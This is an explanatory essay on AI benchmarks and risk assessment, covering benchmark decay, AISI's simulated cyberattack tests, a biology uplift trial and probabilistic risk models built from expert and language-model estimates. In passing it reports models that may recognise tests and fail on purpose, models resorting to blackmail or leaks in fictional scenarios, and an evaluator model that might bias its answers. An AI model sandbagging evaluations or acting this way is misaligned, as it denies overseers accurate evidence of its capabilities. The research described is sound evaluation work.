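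As models improve, benchmark makers need harder questions. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of these questions rises faster and faster, because few people can write them. A suitable author has to know a field deeply, understand how AI models fail, and establish a correct answer where experts may disagree, so ten thousand ordinary question writers can't replace a hundred very good ones. Esposito and Zhang also argue that private companies invest too little in benchmarks, because regulators, customers and competitors get much of the benefit without paying for it.

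Their evidence for the shortage comes from micro1, which supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. Its data cover more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

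This shows that people pay more for difficult work, but not that the cost of benchmark questions rises ever more steeply, which is an assumption of the model. The tasks covered AI training as well as evaluation, and micro1 sells the labour that the paper calls scarce.

Esposito and Zhang also expect hard questions to leak less than easy ones, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings. SWE-bench Verified is a counterexample, because leaks there seem to have helped most on problems that were almost impossible to solve without inside knowledge, and those problems came from public code.

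AI can take over some of the experts' work. OpenAI found that its agents made it practical to check benchmark questions in far greater depth than before. Marking answers is harder to automate. Moritz Hardt explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that AI judges are biased in their own favour. Researchers can correct for this by comparing some of the judges' marks with human ones, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would. An AI judge could therefore halve the need for experts, but that need would still grow as models improve.

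### Whether decay is inevitable

Gasser and colleagues conclude from leaks, saturation and gaming that the decay of measures is structural, meaning that it follows from the way AI companies compete and would happen to any test, however well designed. In their view, replacing each failed benchmark with a better one only delays the problem. They propose that regulators and standards bodies plan in advance for benchmarks to fail.

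Every major evaluation framework would have an expiry date, after which its benchmarks would be invalid unless revalidated. A standing review would check whether scores still reflected the abilities or risks they were meant to measure. Reviewers would look for sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best models, leaked questions, and scores that rose without any improvement in real use. Evaluators with different incentives would also check one another's work.

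These remedies make sense even if decay is common rather than universal. An expiry date requires anyone who wants to keep using a test to show that it is still valid. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and a scheduled review might have caught the test's faults sooner.

The standing review also needs some other way to measure an ability to find out whether a benchmark score still tracks it. If reviewers had a good one, they could use it instead of the benchmark. They could check a cheap test against an expensive one, for instance by having experts examine a sample of a model's real work once a year, but the shortage of experts would again be a problem. Expiry dates also interrupt comparisons over time, and a law that refers to a benchmark would have to specify what applies after the benchmark expires.

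Esposito and Zhang recommend slowing the decay by keeping current questions secret while publishing everything else, including who writes the questions, how they check for leaks and when they retire old ones. But outsiders can't repeat a test they can't see, so they would have to trust the institution that runs it. For this reason, Esposito and Zhang want that institution to be independent of the companies it tests.

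Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks, including Goodhart's law, but points out that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning for decades. Researchers competed intensely on ImageNet for nearly ten years, yet models ranked almost the same on a new test set from 2019, even though their scores fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

Even that fall may have had little to do with gaming. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the paper on the new test, also gives results for another selection of new images, counting an answer as correct if the right label is among a model's five best guesses. Under this looser rule, the top 13 models lost between 0.5 and 1 percentage point, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. If years of competition had badly inflated the original scores, the models should have done much worse on any new images. The size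 of the fall seems to depend a good deal on which images the testers choose and how they mark the answers.

Hardt describes a more demanding experiment with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. Its makers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than the scores themselves, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

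ImageNet is evidence against the idea that competition always ruins a measure. Gasser and colleagues could reply that they predict decay only under "sufficient" pressure, but then no surviving benchmark could count against their prediction, because they could always say the pressure on it was insufficient. Goodhart's more cautious wording fits ImageNet better than the popular version of his law does.

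### A ranking or a level

Rankings stay accurate when a flaw affects every model about equally. The designs in the ImageNot experiment all learned from the same data, but language models learn from different data, which their developers often keep secret. A model that has memorised 40% of a test and can solve 55% of the rest will score 73%, while a better model that has memorised 10% and can solve 60% of the rest will score 64%. Private testing also distorts rankings if only some companies do it. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could submit many versions and publish the best.

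Hardt compares the problem to an exam in which a worse student has crammed and a better one hasn't, and suggests training every model on the same relevant material before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a version of this method that needs no separate training data. Before the preparation, the same models ranked quite differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. Afterwards the rankings agreed much more closely, and two tests that had already agreed still did.

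Preparing models equally could help researchers compare them fairly, but it requires permission to train them, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. It also means that researchers test the models after extra training, rather than the released versions that the public uses. Equal preparation doesn't solve another problem Hardt acknowledges, which is that adding a weak model to a benchmark that combines many different tasks can change how the other models rank.

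A regulator usually needs to know a model's absolute level of performance, which a stable ranking doesn't provide. If a rule requires 70% on an image recognition test for use in a warehouse robot, a model that scores 75% on the old test passes. If it loses 11 to 14 points on the new test, as the ImageNet models did, it scores between 61% and 64% and fails. The ranking may be unchanged because every other model dropped by the same amount, but the regulator still has to decide whether to approve the robot, and the two tests lead to opposite decisions.

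A ranking could help if one of the models in it has a known record. If people have used a model for two years without serious accidents, a regulator might reasonably give less scrutiny to a new one that ranks below it on tests of dangerous capabilities. This would work only if the ranking held for the danger in question and the new model didn't underperform on purpose. It would be least useful for the models that worry regulators most, because when a model ranks above all its predecessors, there is no higher-ranked model with a known record to compare it to.

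## Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

When a regulator asks how dangerous a new model is, the answer is often a measure of what it can do, such as the share of hacking tasks it completed. The danger also depends on who will be able to use the model and what they could attack with it.

Researchers who study floods or industrial accidents usually split risk into parts, and the same parts work for AI. A hazard is something a model could contribute to, such as a break-in at a hospital's computer network. Exposure is who can use the model, and on what. Vulnerability is how badly defended the targets are. Harm is the damage that results. A capability score is direct evidence only about the hazard.

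Suppose a model takes over a poorly defended network in 30% of attempts. If a bank's security staff use it only on a copy of their own network, it may make the bank safer. If its developer sells it to the public but blocks hacking requests and closes suspicious accounts, some criminals will probably still find it useful. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone with suitable computers can run it without those safeguards. The score is 30% in all three cases. Even in the third, the model may achieve little against a well-defended company.

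Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stressed that its cyber results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model, and it tested the model's safeguards separately, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Access also changes over time. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that on AISI's tests, models with published weights were about four months behind the best closed models on narrow cyber tasks and about seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Restricting a powerful model may therefore only delay wide access to its abilities.

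Two models that fail equally often can pose very different risks if one is used far more. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave substandard answers 12.5% of the time. But the researchers put ChatGPT's share of such use at 59% and Claude's at 3%, and estimated the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic one. The gap in harm is smaller than the nearly 20-fold gap in use because the OpenAI model's answers fell short by less on average. These figures are rough because they depend on guesses about how often teenagers ask for such advice and on marks from an AI evaluator, which agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of a sample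 of 30.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) prefer to assess whole AI systems, including the tools and interfaces around a model. They also describe an established cybersecurity method that splits risk into how often attackers act, how vulnerable the target is and how much it stands to lose. A hacking benchmark doesn't directly measure any of these.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

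Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in Normal Tech, that whether an output is harmful often depends on what somebody later does with it. The model doesn't have that information, so they conclude that it can prevent misuse only by refusing many harmless requests as well.

Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may ask an employee to open an attachment before a deadline, like thousands of genuine emails. The danger is in the attachment, which the attacker needn't show to the model. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. In research they cite, true but misleading information increased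 vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attacks arrive. Email scanners, for example, work on phishing whether a person or an AI wrote it. They also want assessments of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. In 2024 they considered the marginal risk from open models low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software vulnerabilities needs revisiting because models have become much better at hacking.

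The claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests, since it is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they make exceptions for material that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help people choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call model-level measures useless, so the disagreement is largely about how many exceptions there are.

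The hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor would be a capability that is dangerous in nearly any setting, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through every step of making and releasing a pandemic virus. If a model with that ability had millions of users, just one of them could start a pandemic, and no safeguard like an email scanner could stop it. They could answer that even this model would be safe on a locked computer with a few trusted users. That's true, but a developer deciding whether to release it to the public would need to know little beyond the capability itself.

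The phishing example also depends on the model writing only the email. An agent that also builds the malicious web page has the context it needs to refuse, though a careful attacker could give the two jobs to different models.

Whether anything like the virus-making model exists is a factual question. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that information was the main obstacle for bioterrorists. They thought the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells without killing them, and spreading the pathogen.

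### From virology questions to the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, including the Virology Capabilities Test. People often take high scores on such tests as a sign that AI could help a novice make a virus. The researchers ran a randomised trial to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's performance over what they could do without it, among novices.

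In a study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Half had the internet without AI tools, and the other half had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the laboratory work. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

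Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers then pooled the results of all five laboratory tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could plausibly be anything from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many.

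This gives little support to the idea that a model that beats experts on a test can turn novices into capable virologists. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer, whereas experts write the benchmark questions. A high score on those questions can accurately measure what the model knows and still be weak evidence of what a beginner can do with it.

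The trial doesn't rule out risk either. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. So few people finished that even a doubling of the odds of success would have produced a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. People with some training might gain more from AI than the novices did.

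The setting differed from a real attempt in ways that could make the estimate too high or too low. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find, but they could study only during the sessions. Most important, the models they used are now old. They had OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and it can't be an estimate for models released a year later.

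### An attack on an undefended network

AISI tried to close a similar gap in cybersecurity. It tests models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but an attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no second tries, would complete all 32 only 19% of the time.

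AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that runs from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview completed the network attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

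The network attack test, The Last Ones, is better evidence of danger than a set of questions, because the model has to carry out a long plan. But the test starts with the attacker already inside the network. No defenders try to remove the model, and it isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and it already has access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

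AISI measured the hazard while keeping exposure and vulnerability at levels that favour the attacker. Outside the test, both can change while the score stays the same. For example, a hospital can lower its risk from Mythos Preview by installing security updates promptly and limiting who can log in.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

Even tests that claim to measure safety, rather than skill at hacking or virology, often don't measure how severe a failure would be. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of these safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. On such a test, a model that insults one user in a hundred can get the same 99% as a model that gives one user in a hundred instructions for a weapon. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels on principle. The review also found that 81% tested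 only for risks their makers had defined in advance. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

They make ten recommendations. Several would widen what benchmarks cover, for example by having makers list the risks they leave out and search for failures nobody has predicted. Others would bring scores closer to risk by having makers combine failure rates with data on how often people make the requests being tested, add safety margins for whatever the test misses, and grade severity on a scale they can justify, as trauma doctors do with injuries. The rest include stating whose values decided what counts as harm, recording exact model and prompt versions, drawing test cases from real conversations, and revising the tests with the people affected.

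In one example, Yu and colleagues use GPT-4 Turbo, which failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in a benchmark called HarmBench. They assume that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, that about 1% are attempts to get round the safeguards, and that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, costing about $31,600 per case. Multiplying these figures by the failure rate gives an expected cost of roughly $10,000 a year. With the same failure rate, a platform with 100 times as many queries would face a cost of around $1 million. The estimate is probably too high because the 1% includes attempts that have nothing to do with copyright, but critics can see which number to challenge.

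A safety benchmark can also mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their paper after the practice of presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 standard capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, choosing the combination that best captured the differences between the models. Then they checked how closely rankings on various safety tests followed that score. In these results, a positive correlation means that more capable models looked safer:

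| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

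For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore raise its scores on the first three safety tests just by training a bigger model. The improvement may still be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect. But a bigger model may also be more useful to an attacker, so its safety score and the risk it poses can rise together.

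Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge follow capability more closely than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it. On BBQ, the bias test, for example, the correlation with capability changes from −0.37 to 0.77 when the passages include the information needed to answer.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that they measure three distinct things, one of which is strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and a model's strictness had almost no connection with its performance on TruthfulQA.

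Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a safety benchmark's link with capability can depend on how testers score it. The R-Judge benchmark asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Scores that reward spotting unsafe records rose with general knowledge, but the share of safe records correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with the knowledge test MMLU. R-Judge's official score is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

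In the same research, models with more general knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The evidence is limited, because the researchers used models from 2024 and 2025 and ran each one only once per benchmark. A strong trade-off between two safety tests among their first seven models also disappeared once the sample grew to 18. Ren and colleagues' results, from 26 chat models released in 2024, may not hold for current models either.

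### When a failed test rules out a risk

Capability tests can still rule out some risks. If a harm requires an ability that a model lacks, the model can't contribute to it in that way, however many people have access and however weak the defences are. The biology trial took eight weeks and 153 participants, and a capability test would make such a trial unnecessary for a model that couldn't answer basic questions about cells.

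Failing a test is the strongest evidence that a model can't do the real task when the test is easier than the task. A model that can't take over the simulated network in The Last Ones, which nobody is defending, is unlikely to take over a well-defended one. Passing doesn't show that a model could take over a defended network, so the simulation is better for identifying models too weak to be dangerous than for measuring how dangerous stronger ones are.

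A model's failure on a test rules out a risk only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. In its first evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

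Testers can miss an ability in other ways. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), so an attacker who used more tokens could expect better results. AISI also says it may slightly underestimate open models because it didn't tune them for its tests. When a model fails a long attack, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks hacking skills or loses track of its plan. Better software around the model might fix the second problem. A model might also recognise the test and fail on purpose.

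Risk also depends on chance and the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. But an attacker who can try 20 times has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

Evaluators also have to distinguish between a model that refuses a harmful task and one that can't do it. AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran, gives a model harmful tasks and measures how much of each one it completes. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable models in the group, had the best safety score, 0.89. It may have refused the tasks or just been bad at them, and either would raise its safety score. Only inability would rule out the risk, because users can often talk a model out of a refusal.

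Fewer of the most advanced models now fail the easy tests. These models beat experts on biology questions, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the 32-step attack. Evaluators can no longer use an easy test to rule out serious risk from these models, so they need evidence that takes more work to collect. AISI plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. In biology, the equivalent would be another laboratory trial with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

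## Estimating risk as probability times harm

Some researchers want to use measurements of capability to estimate risk. They would put a number on every step between an AI model's test score and the eventual damage, including the steps that no test measures, and multiply the numbers together.

Engineers have estimated risk this way for nuclear power stations since the 1970s, and call it probabilistic risk assessment. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. An event tree is a diagram that starts with something going wrong, such as a station losing its power supply, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the catastrophe, such as damage to the reactor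 core, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

The diagrams let engineers use the failure rates of parts that fail fairly often to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. Suppose a station has two backup generators, and each fails to start once in 100 power cuts. If the failures are independent, both generators fail once in 10,000 power cuts. But if one power cut in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. An engineer who left out the flood would underestimate the probability of losing both generators by a factor of about 11, even with the right failure rate for each one.

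Regulators can set limits on risks estimated this way. The US aviation authority requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite this rule in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* as an example of what AI regulators could do if they had estimates of risk as well as capability.

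### Small differences, multiplied

A simple risk model of a cyberattack needs four numbers: how many attackers there are, how many times each one tries each year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Their product is the expected damage per year.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year. An attack succeeds only if the group completes four steps, and each successful attack causes $2 million of damage. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, one attempt in 16 succeeds, and the expected damage from the 200 attempts is $25 million a year.

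| Chance of success at each step | Relation between the steps | Successful attacks a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Independent | 12.5 | $25 million |
| 0.6 | Independent | 25.9 | $52 million |
| 0.7 | Independent | 48.0 | $96 million |
| 0.5 | Perfectly correlated | 100 | $200 million |

Two competent experts could easily disagree about whether a step succeeds 50% or 60% of the time. If they disagree this way about all four steps, the higher estimate is about twice the lower one, because each step multiplies the ratio between them by 1.2. If the attack had ten steps, the higher estimate would be about six times the lower one.

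The last row returns to a probability of 0.5 and changes only the assumption that the steps are independent. If the four steps are independent, one attempt in 16 succeeds. If they are perfectly correlated, a group that can manage one step can manage them all, so half of all attempts succeed and the damage is eight times as high. Real attacks presumably fall in between. AI may make the steps more correlated, since a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

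### From a test score to a sum in dollars

Murray and Barrett's team, mostly from the research organisation SaferAI, propose a six-step method for building such risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

The researchers first chose scenarios. They combined types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in their example, and looked for ones that were realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI. The nine they kept range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state stealing missile designs.

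They then broke each scenario into the same four factors as the example above. To estimate an attack's chance of success, they took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. In their risk models, an attack succeeds only if every tactic it needs succeeds.

The researchers next estimated a baseline, the expected damage if attackers got no useful help from AI. They used incident reports, police and government data and security companies' publications, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each risk model. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, the researchers gave one of them 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only one reviewer, and someone who spots planted errors may still miss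 unintentional ones. The underlying data are also poor, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

The fourth step is to find an indicator of what an AI model can do, which for now means a benchmark. The researchers used Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which they describe as a set of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report bugs. Many attacks begin with social engineering, which means deceiving people. Neither benchmark tests this, so experts had to guess how good a model that solves these tasks would be at it.

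Turning a benchmark result into an input also required a large simplification. Murray and colleagues ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest and treated an AI model as able to solve every task up to some rank. The best system they knew of had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks. It had failed 12 of those and solved three much harder ones. They call the procedure imperfect, but every later estimate that uses BountyBench starts from it.

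### Asking the experts

No data connect benchmark scores to the number of successful break-ins to company networks. The fifth step therefore uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers asked them to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed at a particular step of an attack.

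For each question, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and answered again individually. In one scenario, criminals use ransomware to lock or steal the data of a small or medium-sized company and demand payment. This scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

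The answers varied in quality. One expert apparently ignored the no-AI baseline and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same estimate for one factor regardless of how hard the tasks the AI could solve were. Experts whose estimates are far from the rest of the group's have reason to be less sure, so the researchers checked whether outlying estimates came with wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

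In the method's final step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure. For quantities such as damage, the average of each range is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

where the computer first adjusts the lowest and highest values to match the expert's stated confidence. If those limits are $1 million and $15 million and the most likely damage is $2 million, the mean is $4 million. In the earlier example this would double the expected damage from $25 million to $50 million a year, though nobody's best guess has changed. The expert's idea of a very bad case therefore matters a lot, and it is probably the number for which the expert has least evidence.

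The method handles dependence between steps better than simple multiplication does, because experts estimate the probability of each step given success at the one before. If four steps were perfectly correlated and the first had a probability of 0.5, the right estimates would be 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which multiply to the correct 0.5. This works only if experts adjust their estimates properly, which is hard when an attacker repeats a tactic several times. The researchers also leave out the link between success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. If raising the probability of each step from 0.5 to 0.6 also increased attempts by half, the expected damage in the example would be $78 million instead of $52 million.

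### What the nine risk models produced

Murray and colleagues express each total as a multiple of the baseline. They advise against using the exact figures in decisions and consider comparisons more useful. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The totals were significantly higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increases, so AI seemed to help criminals attack both more often and more effectively.

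The experts' estimates for ransomware against smaller companies had such a long upper tail that at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were lower than the headline average. A government planning for a typical year would want a different figure from the simulation than an insurer worried about a ruinous one. The simulation may still understate extreme losses, because the experts described their uncertainty about average damage rather than how bad a single attack could get. The researchers recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

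In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI seemed to reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to unreliable AI tools, which can mislead the attackers who use them, and partly to the shape of the estimates. The baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, while the estimates with AI were often narrower and more symmetrical. Suppose the baseline damage ranges from $1 million to $15 million, as above, with a most likely value of $2 million and a mean of $4 million. If someone estimating the damage with AI raises the most likely value to $2.5 million but gives a range of only $1 million to $5 million, the mean drops to about $2.7 million. AI then seems to cut the damage by a third, even though the most likely value rose.

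### Language models as simulated experts

Those narrower ranges came from language models. Human experts had estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, but the nine risk models needed thousands of estimates. So the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented identities, such as an experienced leader of simulated attacks on large companies, and asked it for the remaining estimates. A human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

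In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If two quantities are each 70% lower, the total is 9% as large. For the scenario as a whole, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the researchers had told them that it could solve all the easier ones too.

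Closer agreement with human experts would not prove the simulated experts accurate, because human experts also disagree with one another. In an earlier test, the language model's estimates were closer to those of one group of human experts than to those of another. The five simulated experts were also one language model given five identities, so their opinions were not independent. They agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which may reflect a lack of variety rather than better knowledge.

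Jackson and colleagues' paper grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists. Some were concerned that the method was new and had not been validated. Others wanted to develop it because few people understand both AI and a subject such as pathogens, and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues also warn that it is circular to use language models to judge the danger of language models. A more capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. For now, simulated experts seem most useful for a rough first pass that shows where human experts should spend their time.

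### A network built around a threshold

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Krystal Jackson and a partly different group of colleagues propose estimating the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a preset threshold, rather than the cost of particular kinds of attack, as the SaferAI team does. Crossing the threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

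Their tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain factor and each arrow shows that one factor influences another. Nodes might include the AI model's skill, the attackers' resources and the quality of the target's defences. Users can revise the probabilities when evidence arrives. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model would give criminals substantial help. The model then passes a test with a pass rate of 90% among models that would give such help and 30% among the rest. The chance rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%.

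The SaferAI team also uses a Bayesian network, but a sparse one, in which each step of an attack depends only on the step before and a benchmark score. The team assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders don't respond. Jackson's proposal includes defences and other safeguards as nodes, so in principle it could be used to estimate how much a company's safeguards lower the risk, which the company would certainly want to know when deciding on a release.

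Bayesian networks require many estimates. A node with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and a node with ten needs 1,024. The nine experts in the ransomware study took weeks or months to estimate their 50 probabilities. The arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

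*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says its method has two advantages over simpler ones. The first is that experts can describe the conditions for a catastrophe without a record of past ones, which is correct and equally true of the fault trees of 1975. The second is that giving each node a range of values prevents false precision. This is overstated, because a range prevents false precision only if it is wide enough, and the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the uncertain baseline could justify.

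### What reactor engineers have and AI modellers lack

The engineers of 1975 knew what a reactor consisted of and roughly how its parts could fail, but there is no comparable list for general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues consider this difference crucial, because a risk model can't include a failure that nobody has thought of. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce the problem by having assessors work through an organised list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, and ask what each could lead to. This makes oversights less likely, but Wisakanto's group acknowledges that the results still depend on the assessors' subjective judgement.

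The group also reports risk in broad bands instead of exact figures. If each band covered a factor of ten, the estimates of $25 million, $52 million and $96 million in the earlier example would all fall between $10 million and $100 million, so the bands would not show the experts' disagreement. The $200 million estimate would still fall in the next band up. A small change can also move an estimate near the edge of a band into the next one. For example, a success rate of 0.71 at each step would give $102 million.

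If analysts add up the damage from nine kinds of attack, the total also leaves out every other kind, so workshop participants thought that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound. This is a serious weakness for a regulator who wants to know that the risk is below some limit. But the sum is a true lower bound only if the individual estimates aren't too high, and SaferAI's might be, because its risk models don't include the AI safeguards that would stop some criminals or the improvements some companies would make to their defences. Nobody knows whether including the missing kinds of attack would raise the total more than including these two factors would lower it.

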